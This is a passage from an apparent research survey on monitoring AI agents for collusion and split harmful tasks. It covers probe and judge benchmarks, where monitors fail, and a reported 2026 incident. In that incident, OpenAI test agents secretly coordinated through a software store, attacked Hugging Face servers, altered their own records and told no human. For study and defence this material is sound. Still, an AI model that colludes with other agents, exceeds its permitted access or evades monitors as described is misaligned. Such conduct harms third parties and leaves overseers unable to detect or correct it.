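A language model monitoring a group can judge each message separately or remember earlier ones. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, October 2026) compared these approaches. The monitors watched a public work channel used by groups of three, five or seven agents. In each group, two agents had a hidden aim and were trying to find each other. One kind of monitor saw a single message at a time, another kept running notes, and a third read the whole conversation after it ended. Each gave suspicion scores from 0 to 10.

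Kaushik and colleagues tested 36 combinations of agents and monitors, and AUROC was below 0.70 in 24 of them. With the threshold set to flag 5% of honest agents, the monitor in 31 of the 36 combinations caught fewer than half of the pairs that had found each other. Even at that threshold, a channel with seven honest agents would have a 30% chance of at least one false alarm, if errors are independent.

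Running notes helped when Gemini agents had guidance on how to signal to each other, but not when they had to work it out themselves. Reading the whole conversation afterwards was also much less effective when the agents had no guidance. The share of successful pairs caught fell from 82% to 22% with a Gemini monitor and from 78% to 38% with a Claude monitor.

Some monitors also received a description of the agents' strategies, drawn from other trials. The description most consistently helped the monitors that kept running notes, probably because they could collect small signs of a known pattern. Even with the description, monitors caught only 27% to 54% of the successful pairs when the agents had no guidance.

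In a simpler game in the same paper, a monitor could fine an agent for proposing that two players take points from a third. The monitors identified an indirect proposal as attempted collusion in 81% to 99% of their written explanations, which suggests that understanding the messages is not the main difficulty. When they did not impose a large fine, the reason given was that the message could also be innocent. Giving a monitor more memory doesn't remove that doubt unless the rest of the conversation makes the innocent reading less likely.

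### Three pitfalls in testing collusion monitors

In November 2026, Mohsin and Rahman showed that some of the best results for collusion monitors have little to do with detecting a decision to collude. They ran 2,500 committee discussions based on NARCBench's Core scenarios, along with 1,476 simulated code reviews. In each committee, three to eight copies of a Qwen model talked for four rounds and then voted. Colluders tried to win the vote for a target option that the evidence didn't support. In 412 of the 1,000 attempts, every colluder voted for the target.

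The other discussions included several control groups that resemble colluders in one respect:

- **Honest private coordination.** The agents have extra instructions and a private channel, but an honest motive.
- **Refusal.** The agents receive the colluders' exact instructions plus a sentence saying that they have decided not to go along. They then refuse in the private channel.
- **Open preference.** The agents favour the target and are free to say so.

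Outcome leakage is a pitfall when a monitor scores a discussion after the vote. The monitor then has access to whether anyone voted for the target, which is also how the experimenters decide that collusion succeeded. A rule that checked for such votes and ignored the discussion reached an AUROC of 0.990. Mohsin and Rahman avoid this by scoring every attempt before the vote, including those that fail.

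A monitor may also detect the instruction to collude rather than the decision to do so. In NARCBench's main tests, every colluder had such an instruction and no honest agent did, so a probe could score well by recognising the instruction. Results from the groups that refused to collude or coordinated honestly show whether this happened.

| Detector | AUROC in an easier test | AUROC with a control |
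|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 0.97 after the vote | 0.67 before the vote |
| NARCBench's probe method | 1.00 on Core | 0.46 against agents that refused |
| AcMAS, rebuilt from its description | 0.93 against uninstructed agents | 0.57 against agents that refused |
| Probe trained with the control groups | 1.00 against agents that refused | 0.61 with the instructions removed |

AcMAS, a published detector, flags agents whose activations differ from normal. A rebuilt version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of agents that refused and 76% of honest coordinators, but only 19% of agents with no special instructions.

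The last row of the table concerns Mohsin and Rahman's strongest probe, which was trained on the control groups and separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But the refusers' prompts contained an extra sentence about refusing, which the probe could use. When Mohsin and Rahman deleted the instructions and private messages from both groups' prompts and recomputed the activations, most of the difference disappeared. The probe also flagged 59% of colluders who had the instruction but never acted on it. Deleting text gives the probe unfamiliar inputs, which may account for part of the drop. The same test on code reviews and two other models left somewhat more signal, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.80.

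NARCBench's near-perfect blackjack result is open to the same doubt, since the colluding players had instructions and a private conversation that the honest players lacked. Mohsin and Rahman didn't repeat the blackjack test with players who refused to collude. The partner-outsider test is less open to this doubt, because a partner that receives a code and ignores it shouldn't react to the wording, but Denamganaï didn't include such a partner.

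Comparisons between probes and monitors that read text can also mislead. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that was given the option each agent supported in each round. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught only 5% of attempts, compared with 86% for their strongest probe. They conclude that the public record contains little evidence, so a text monitor's poor score doesn't show that it is bad at interpreting text.

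The reported 5% ceiling applies only to a monitor that uses only the agents' stated positions. All four of the paper's text monitors did better on the same discussions, and the best, a Mistral model acting as a judge, caught 25%. It must have used other clues, such as tone or the way agents argued.

Mohsin and Rahman tested whether a probe can detect an agent's decision to collude. They gave agents identical instructions and let each one choose whether to join, so a probe trained on these choices couldn't rely on the instructions to tell the agents apart. With the instructions removed, the probe separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73, so the activations contain some information about the decision. The researchers also trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, with no instruction in any prompt. Their strongest probe separated these agents from the controls almost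 perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995, but at its original threshold it also flagged 21% to 28% of the control runs. The probe trained on choices flagged no control runs, but it caught only 14% of the runs with the implanted goal.

At a 1% false-positive rate, the best version of the probe trained on choices caught 45% of attempts in ordinary committee discussions, and training on more examples didn't help. The probe's worst false alarms were for honest agents that coordinated in private, because it responds more to private agreement than to an intention to deceive.

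## The OpenAI agents that coordinated across isolated sessions in 2026

In most tests of collusion monitors, experimenters arrange the collusion and decide what the monitor reads. In July 2026, a far larger group of OpenAI's agents than those tests use coordinated without anyone asking them to, and investigators later obtained almost all of their messages and transcripts. The incident is therefore an unusually good test of whether real coordination between sessions is visible in single transcripts. It mostly was, and many transcripts contained plain evidence of it, but no monitor was reading them at the time, and the people who noticed parts of the problem did not put the parts together.

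### A message board in a software store

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. It had launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sessions and intended them to have no contact. But the agents installed software from the same internal store, Artifactory, and on 8 July some began leaving messages there.

The evaluation nonprofit METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated and counted about 1,200 agents that had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

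Most of the agents on the board were stuck. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. A previously unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other, so a monitor with limited time could have started with the sessions that were making no progress.

The files on the board are a real example of information contained in a set of outputs but not in any single one. Each entry had a length limit, so agents cut their files into pieces. METR identified 5,855 files in 1,048,169 entries, an average of 179 entries per file, and some files took thousands. A single entry looks like a meaningless string of characters. METR's AI analysts recovered about three quarters of the files by putting the pieces in order and joining them.

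Judging each entry separately would have revealed almost nothing about the files' contents. However, the transcript of the agent that posted a file should show the agent preparing and sending it, so information scattered over hundreds of outputs can still be available in one transcript.

### Four warnings

Agents had been using the store this way since 12 May, when one of them left a note asking others for a missing file. OpenAI had four warnings between then and 19 July.

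| Date | Who noticed | What they found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI has not described any action |
| 27 June | A security tool, then on-call staff | A scan of the research network, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents and their message board | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
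| 4–5 July | Monitoring systems, then incident responders | The store had crashed under the agents' traffic, and agents had gained administrator access to it | Rebuilt the store |
| 19 July | A security tool, then incident responders | Unusual activity involving the store's credentials | Stopped the test and investigated |

The team in May and the on-call staff in June both knew about the message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the board or its significance. They were dealing with a compromised server, so they blocked the known way in and replaced the server with one that had no messages on it. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents had a new board running the next day.

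One group had seen a note in the wrong place, another a network scan, and a third a crashed server, each of which could pass for a small event. Anyone with all three reports would have known that agents had been communicating for weeks, that they had taken over the store they used to communicate, and that OpenAI was about to restart the same test. OpenAI says such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which may be why no one received all three reports.

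The 27 June alert alone was arguably enough to act on, since staff had traced a network scan to agents that were communicating without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts the alert among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI linked its investigation to the attack only by comparing evidence with Hugging Face, which had announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that the name of OpenAI's store had appeared in its own investigation.

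### Was one transcript enough?

The coordination may have been hard to see because it took place between sessions, in which case OpenAI needed a monitor that pooled them. Alternatively, it may have been clearly visible in single transcripts, and nobody was looking.

The agents' written reasoning strongly supports the second reading. One agent reacted to the board with "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Another recognised that the attack was "outside intended scope" but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A monitor can see a problem there from one transcript. The team in May also seems to have learned of the board by observing one agent.

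METR reached its figure of about 700 attackers by having GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts one stretch at a time and mark any sign of an attack on Hugging Face. This amounts to a per-transcript monitor, and it found hundreds of participants. But METR had told the model exactly what to look for and gave it only transcripts that mentioned the board or the intrusion, so the result doesn't show how often such a monitor would raise false alarms in ordinary sessions.

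OpenAI makes the stronger claim that the monitors of written reasoning it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. On OpenAI's timeline, the first message appeared on the new board at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, and the agents first obtained internal secrets from Hugging Face's server at 04:38 on 11 July. If that counts as the breach, the monitors would have had about a day and a half to detect the board and still give a day's warning. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote.

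A monitor might miss even a group this large. Three hours after the first message on what became the main board, 53 agents had posted there. If a monitor recognised only 10% of such agents and its misses were independent, it would still have a 99.6% chance of catching at least one of the 53. But its misses probably wouldn't be independent, because nearly all the agents ran on the same model and were doing much the same thing. A monitor that failed to flag one agent using the board might well miss all 53.

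False alarms would also have been less of a problem than usual, because the behaviour was common. If 1,200 of 30,000 sessions used the board, a monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would raise 960 real alarms and 288 false ones. In the earlier example, with 100 harmful sessions in a million, the same monitor raised more than 100 false alarms for each real one.

OpenAI's claim still has weaknesses. The monitors did not run on these tests because OpenAI had concentrated them on its staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI also used its investigation's findings to improve its monitor's recall for this type of behaviour in reviews of past sessions. If the current monitor includes these improvements, its success on this incident is weak evidence of how the monitor would have performed in July or how it will perform on a new kind of misbehaviour. METR did not check the claim, which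 was outside the scope of its investigation.

Hindsight greatly helped METR find agents that had altered their own records. An early sweep for deceptive behaviour missed the practice, but METR found many cases once it knew what to look for and wrote a specific sweep.

OpenAI reports two other checks. Its safeguards for customers, which OpenAI had turned off for the test, would have flagged the ExploitGym sessions as unsafe. But this has little to do with coordination, because hacking was the assigned task and the safeguards would presumably flag an honest, isolated session too. The other check, auto-review, is more relevant. It uses a second model to examine actions that need special permission before the agent carries them out. In preliminary tests on sessions from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for this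 check either.

Single transcripts were much less useful for judging how serious the problem was. A person who saw one agent reading a message board in May could not tell whether the board had two users or a thousand. METR examined 30 randomly chosen transcripts and found that 9 of the agents had received work that began with the same coordinating agent, sometimes through intermediaries. A person reading one of those nine agents' transcripts would have seen a request from another agent, but not the plan behind it, which involved hundreds of agents. This may be part of why the staff who knew about the board did not treat it as urgent. A pooled measure, such as the number of sessions posting to the store each hour, would have shown the scale without anyone reading a message.

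A monitor reading one transcript at a time could probably have detected the coordination, because many transcripts were incriminating on their own. Most of this evidence therefore doesn't meet the definition of spread information. Pooling the transcripts would mainly have helped show how large the coordination was and how it was structured.

The agents did not report this to any human. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered doing so and found between three and six. Some of these raised their concerns on the message board instead.

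### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new measures mostly extend the monitoring of single sessions to places it didn't cover before. The company aims to monitor written reasoning wherever a model has access to tools, including in training and testing. TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that the added monitoring takes 20% of computing power. The monitors look for behaviour such as deception, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI's list of behaviours that may require escalation now includes unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs, but its published plan doesn't describe a monitor that reads different sessions together.

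The rules for responding to alarms may matter more than the monitors, since the test kept running after an alarm on 27 June because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor picks up concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. This makes false alarms more disruptive, because any that staff can't quickly clear may interrupt an experiment.

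### How investigators rebuilt the whole

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Its two main sources were a set of transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and a copy of the storage area that the agents had used as their main message board. The copy held about 20 million entries. Agents began their messages with the same two letters, which separated about 1.2 million entries from the rest.

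OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. To test how complete this set was, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those to a transcript. A larger check by OpenAI led to an estimate that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

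OpenAI then ran a simpler search for any ExploitGym transcript from that week that mentioned both the board's location and the two-letter marker. It found 1,196 transcripts, which brought the total to about 1,300. When METR repeated its test on 100 messages, it found the exact action that wrote 93 of them and the likely author of another six, so searching for the board had missed very little. The earlier search for signs of harm had missed about 70% of the activity.

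The fuller set also changed METR's conclusions. After its second visit, METR was still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. It could follow the large joint projects from beginning to end only when the set included nearly all the participants.

Putting events in order was also difficult because the transcripts recorded roughly when each session started and ended but not the time of each action. METR's AI analysts looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, for instance in a reply from a website, and estimated the other times from those. They tested this method in about 139,000 trials by hiding a known time and estimating it from the others. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off, which could easily reverse the apparent direction in which information passed between agents.

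The messages were also hard to understand without context because agents filled them with abbreviations and task names. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol pick out the most important messages that each agent wrote and read, and summarise them using the surrounding reasoning. Matching writers with readers then showed what a message meant and whether any agent acted on it.

This work used about $400,000 of model time, or roughly $300 per transcript. Routine monitoring should cost far less, because METR's figure covers twelve sweeps through the transcripts and extensive follow-up work. But many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes), so even one pass over each would be expensive.

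METR had to rely heavily on its AI analysts, which wrote well over a thousand pages, but it found them unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the analyst's account did not mention that this was plainly deceptive.

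About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that METR used for the analysis. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis to protect other agents, but wasn't confident it would have noticed. A pooled monitor built on the same model as the agents it reads might also lie to protect them without being noticed.

Agents can also alter records. METR found false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, and the agents had made all of these entries as small tests. Many other transcripts had gaps for technical reasons. Comparing sources helped with the gaps, because the board still held messages that were missing from the transcripts of the agents that posted them.

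### A second message board on a German wiki

Outsiders with no access to OpenAI's systems discovered another board. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents on an old German-language wiki. The agents were taking a timed test in which they looked up facts on the web, usually in five rounds of questions. They were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it, but they used the wiki to exchange answers and ways around their restrictions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the posts appeared under 3,700 different names over six weeks.

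Reuters reports that the researchers found the wiki in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised behaviour by agents. They could still read most of the posts because the wiki keeps old versions of its pages, including deleted ones. A count of edits per day would have been enough to notice the activity earlier, without understanding the posts, because the site had received about 20 other edits in the previous ten years.

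Some people probably noticed earlier. By 19 June a site administrator was deleting the agents' pages. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the site on 21 June, and the agents almost stopped posting after 22 June. Von Arx and colleagues infer that OpenAI had discovered the board and stepped in. If so, somebody at OpenAI knew that one group of agents was using an improvised message board just before the 27 June alert revealed another group. Von Arx and colleagues think the groups were separate, and OpenAI told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face. Even so, anyone who knew about the first group would have found it harder to dismiss signs of the second.

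No transcript monitor is known to have caught either group at the time. TNW's broader claim that automated detection has caught none of these breakouts is too strong. Automated security tools raised the alerts of 27 June and 19 July, and the public evidence doesn't show what led OpenAI to the wiki.

The wiki also shows how much less a monitor can learn from messages without the sessions behind them. Von Arx and colleagues could easily establish that agents were sharing answers, but it was harder to establish whose agents they were. TechSpot lists the evidence: names that refer to OpenAI, traffic from the cloud service OpenAI uses, page requests from ChatGPT, and the visits from OpenAI's addresses. The abrupt drop in posts after the visits is more convincing than the names or the cloud traffic, since anyone can choose a name and many companies use the same cloud service. By contrast, METR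 could trace nearly every message it sampled to a particular session and read why the agent had sent it.

Nobody knows how many such boards exist. Volunteers soon found more sites that agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

### Why the incident says little about hidden codes

The agents in the Hugging Face attack had a reason to coordinate and a place to do it, but they made little effort to hide from people. METR found that many of them planned to fool the program they thought would grade them, and that they often tried to get past automated security checks. They rarely reasoned about how to avoid human notice, and when they did, the reasoning was weak. They wrote to each other in abbreviated English, on a board that anyone with access to the store could read. Even if a monitor catches this coordination, its recall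 could be far lower against agents that try to hide from it.

Known incidents are also a biased sample. OpenAI's alerts in June and July came from side effects: a network scan, a crashed server and unusual use of credentials. Two agents that exchanged a few short hidden messages would cause none of these. The lack of such cases on record could mean that they never happen or that nobody can detect them.

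METR traced 99 of 100 messages to their authors, but it drew all 100 from a board it already knew about, so the result doesn't show whether it could find an unknown channel. METR also searched the transcripts for other channels and concluded that they carried only a small part of the communication, but that search would probably miss a channel that agents didn't mention or visibly use.

Some of the agents' behavior hints at what agents could do if they wanted secrecy. METR was struck by how quickly the agents understood very terse messages, and suggests this was because they were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. Two agents seem to have independently invented personal mailboxes, about five hours apart. This fits the idea that copies tend towards the same conventions, although both agents had been reading the same board.

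The agents also adopted cryptography when they needed it. On 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another. Agents responded by signing their messages with digital keys, and 19 of them had posted keys within two and a half hours of the first key appearing. A signature proves who wrote a message but doesn't hide its content, so this is not evidence of steganography. It does suggest that the agents kept their messages readable because they had no strong reason to hide them.

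That could change, because OpenAI plans to discourage misaligned behaviour more strongly during training, and the argument from Motwani and colleagues implies that penalising open collusion also rewards any collusion that monitors miss. METR suggests that the agents may have been unconcerned about graders reading their reasoning because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If that is right, the reasoning will remain useful to monitors only as long as developers do not apply such penalties to it.

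## Catching tasks split across sessions and accounts

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign whose operators had split their attacks into innocent-looking tasks for Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The targets included technology companies and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

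Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as they identified them. Some of their evidence came from totals rather than from any one request. At the peak, the agents made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, too fast for a person. Far more data went into Claude than text came out, which showed that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader. Anthropic doesn't mention combining evidence from separate sessions, the step that Brown and colleagues describe.

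Anthropic later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping early-detection systems. The need for these systems has grown, as Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the campaign's methods have spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Besides monitoring, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources as ways to find attackers.

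When a person or program splits a task across sessions, the model never sees the whole task and, unlike in collusion, may not intend any harm. OpenAI's agents wrote about their attack in their reasoning, but a model that thinks it is helping an honest engineer has no plan to reveal. A monitor then has little evidence except the requests and the work they produce. The spying campaign only partly fits this pattern, because the attackers' software also used Claude to divide up the work, so some transcripts may have contained more of the plan than others.

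### How often models notice

DecompBench, a benchmark from *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, June 2026), tests whether agents notice that they are doing part of a harmful task. It contains 253 harmful tasks in eight categories, such as financial crime and tampering with audit records, built from 101 plans written by hand. Each plan is a chart of steps that depend on one another. An agent received either the whole task in one prompt or its parts one at a time, six on average, with the conversation history cleared after each part.

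Six of the seven agents refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks but only 6% to 17% of the split ones. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused 24% of the whole tasks and 2% of the split ones. Refusing any one part counted as refusing the task, so the agents refused an even smaller share of the parts.

These figures measure the agents' own caution rather than a monitor's recall. The closest thing to a monitor was a check with three guard models, small classifiers for harmful text that each read one part at a time and labelled about 97% of the parts harmless. If the flagged parts were spread independently across tasks, about 17% of six-part tasks would contain at least one. But Kothamasu and colleagues used the guards only to confirm that the parts looked harmless, and did not report how often the guards flag ordinary requests, so the flags may not distinguish these parts from ordinary requests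 at all.

### Clustering conversations afterwards

To find related requests, a company has to compare conversations across millions of users, many of whom have shared private information. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this purpose. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model describes each conversation, for instance by its topic, and leaves out private details.
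2. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. A standard algorithm groups similar lists into clusters.
4. Another model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and summary.
5. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that staff can browse.

Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. In a test on nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations, Clio recovered the correct broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. To protect privacy, it discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any cluster whose summary still reveals something private.

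Clio has found abuse that no single conversation revealed. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinating, and removed them. A search for matching text would have missed some of the abuse that Clio found, because the wording varied.

A privacy rule that discards clusters with few accounts would also discard the activity of an attacker who uses only a few. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, lets staff link results to accounts, and limits who can see the results.

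Clio is much less suited to an attack like the ones in DecompBench. Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Six requests among a million would barely affect any cluster, and they might end up in six different clusters because they concern different steps. Clio also analyses conversations after they have happened, and Anthropic said in 2024 that it did not ban accounts based on clusters alone.

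Since then, Anthropic has renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to some outside researchers. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran it on about 250,000 conversations each for Stanford, Oxford and METR, and staff reviewed every cluster before sharing it. Anthropic also commissioned an extra privacy audit, which identified no users. In *CLIOPATRA*, however, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered private details from up to 65% of synthetic medical chats in a local copy of Clio. They argue that such systems need formal privacy guarantees, which the rival system URANIA provides.

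### Clustering requests as they arrive

The monitor that Brown and colleagues published in May 2026 also groups conversations by meaning, but it does so while the attack is under way and can refuse a request. For each new request, it follows these steps:

1. A per-transcript monitor gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1, using only that conversation.
2. An embedding model turns the conversation into a list of numbers.
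3. The monitor compares this list with the centre of each existing cluster. The request joins the most similar cluster, or starts a new one if none is similar enough.
4. The cluster stores the request and its score, removes duplicates and ranks its entries by suspicion.
5. If the request's own score is fairly high, or the cluster has gathered enough evidence, a language-model judge reads the request together with the cluster's most suspicious entries. It then allows or refuses the request.

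A cluster has enough evidence when it holds at least $k$ entries above a minimum score and its $k$ highest scores, $s_{(1)}$ to $s_{(k)}$, add up to a set threshold:

$$s_{(1)} + s_{(2)} + \dots + s_{(k)} \ge \theta_{\text{cluster}}.$$

Suppose $k$ is 4 and the threshold is 1.8. Four accounts send related requests that score 0.5, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4. A per-transcript monitor that refuses only scores above 0.8 would allow all four. The scores sum to 1.85, which is above the threshold, so the judge reads the requests together and may recognise them as steps of one attack.

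This is fast because the monitor never regroups old conversations. With 100,000 earlier conversations, comparing each with every other would take about 5 billion comparisons. If those conversations form 1,000 clusters, the new request needs only 1,000 comparisons, and each is simple arithmetic on two lists of numbers. The slow part is the judge. If $q$ is 1 when the monitor calls the judge and 0 otherwise, the time for a request is

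$$T = T_{\text{score}} + T_{\text{compare}} + q\,T_{\text{judge}}.$$

For about 99% of requests in the tests, the delay was close to that of the per-transcript monitor alone. The rest can take noticeably longer. If 1% of requests needed the judge, a company with a million requests a day would still call it about 10,000 times a day, and would also pay to embed all one million requests.

### What live clustering caught

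To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues hid 50 split cyberattacks in a stream of harmless records from coding agents and web assistants. One model planned each attack and gave the pieces to fresh copies of GPT-5.2, and the monitor could see only the copies. GPT-4.1 mini served as both the per-transcript monitor and the judge. As before, refusing any one harmful request counted as catching the attack. False positives are reported as a share of harmless conversations.

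| Harmless traffic, relative to attack traffic | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Pooled, several settings | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 times | Per-transcript | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 times | Pooled | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Per-transcript | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Pooled, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 times | Per-transcript, more sensitive | 85.0% | 9.01% |

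The gain is clearest in the last two rows. At the same recall, the pooled monitor would wrongly interrupt about 1,170 of 27,200 harmless conversations, compared with about 2,450 for the per-transcript monitor.

The improvement in recall is real but modest. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, recall rose by 10.8 percentage points, or about 5 attacks in 50. Brown and colleagues repeated the test five times with new harmless traffic, but this doesn't show how much the result would change with other attacks.

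Part of the explanation is that the per-transcript monitor already did fairly well, with recall well above the 20% in the paper's other test of split attacks, which used different tasks. An attacker who sends many requests is also more likely to have one refused, and ordinary requests usually reveal some evidence.

The pooled monitor also depends on the scores it is meant to improve on. Requests that score near zero add almost nothing to their cluster, so the judge may never read them. Steps of the same attack can also land in different clusters. Brown and colleagues say the method works when the pieces of an attack leave enough repeated, related evidence.

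More harmless traffic makes split tasks harder to catch, probably because clusters then contain more innocent requests that look slightly suspicious. Suppose 1 in 100 harmless requests scores above 0.4. A cluster of 50 would contain at least one of these about 40% of the time, while a cluster of 500 would contain about five on average. Those five could bring the cluster close to the threshold even without an attacker. The operator then has to raise the threshold, which misses more attacks, or have the judge read more innocent clusters.

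Real traffic would be harder in other ways. Even a ratio of 100 to 1 means a far larger share of attack traffic than a large company is likely to see. The harmless records came largely from collections of ordinary programming and web tasks, so they probably included little of the honest work by security professionals and students that resembles an attack. The test also treated hacking exercises as forbidden, although many people do them legitimately. A current model might do better than GPT-4.1 mini, but it could also improve the per-transcript monitor.

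Over two months, six people tried to defeat successive versions of the monitor. Their attempts led to improvements and showed that the monitor also catches attackers who reuse similar requests across accounts. Brown and colleagues conclude that the monitor helps catch split attacks but does not solve the problem.

### When the monitor knows whose sessions they are

Pooling helped much more in a test where the monitor knew which sessions belonged to the same user. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, track what a user has obtained rather than what the user says it is for. Experts first list the components of each kind of attack. A phishing attack, for example, needs a form that captures passwords and an email to send. A model reads the assistant's answers in each session and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). If $v_j$ is the list of marks for session $j$, the user's total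 is

$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n,$$

where $\lor$ means that a component counts if it appears in at least one session. The monitor flags a user who has collected a set share of the components for any one attack. Repeated and harmless sessions add nothing, so they cannot dilute the evidence as they would dilute an average.

In 336 test cases, a detector that read each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks. A detector that read the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions caught 72.0%, and Magnet caught 75.0%. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 168 attacks and 168 other cases, with 3, 7 and 6 false alarms respectively. Most of the gain came from looking across sessions, since Magnet caught only five more attacks than the simpler pooled detector.

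Its advantage over the per-session detector was 30 percentage points, about three times the gain that Brown and colleagues found at 100 times as much harmless traffic. But Isak and Dressman made the problem easier by testing only two kinds of attack, writing the lists of components in advance and assuming that each attacker used one account. Brown and colleagues' monitor had to find related requests among accounts it could not link.

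### Reading everything can be worse

If related sessions have already been linked, the obvious approach is to give them all to one capable model. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this on 26 attacks and 28 harmless cases, half of which resembled attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each case in three ways: one session at a time, from the full log of messages, and from a memory of the 50 most telling messages. Each original attack had at least one session that looked suspicious on its own. Azarafrooz then had another model reword the suspicious sessions, which left 12 of the 26 attacks with no session that the per-session judge would flag.

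| What the judge read | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | Ordinary harmless cases flagged | Attack-like harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 most telling messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The per-session judge's drop to 14 is partly a result of the test's design, because the rewording continued until that judge no longer flagged anything or the attempts ran out. More surprisingly, when the judge read the full log, it caught 5 of the 12 attacks with no suspicious session but missed 6 others that it had caught one session at a time. Even the longest log filled only 15% of what the model could read, so lack of space doesn't explain the misses. The judge apparently gave a few suspicious messages less weight when they appeared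 among dozens of ordinary ones.

The short memory did best on the reworded attacks and raised the fewest false alarms. The exact ranking is uncertain because the test used few cases and one family of models. Still, the result supports Brown and colleagues' choice to show their judge only the most suspicious entries. Running a per-transcript monitor alongside a pooled one may also help, since the per-session and full-log judges together caught 19 of the reworded attacks.

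### Catching an attack in time

An alarm after the attacker has copied the files may help an investigation, but it doesn't prevent the theft. The October 2026 benchmark from Pramod and colleagues therefore scores when a monitor first raises an alarm. It contains about 6,200 synthetic transcripts, including 582 in which a user splits a harmful task within one conversation. Each harmful transcript has a window $[E, O_{\text{exec}}]$, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the final goal. If $t^*$ is the message at which the monitor first raises an alarm, the monitor gets credit only if

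$$E \le t^* \le O_{\text{exec}}.$$

In the password-stealing example, an alarm at message 25 would count, but alarms at messages 1 and 71 would not. The table gives results for split tasks with Gemma 4 as the monitor. Recall and timing each use their best threshold with a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

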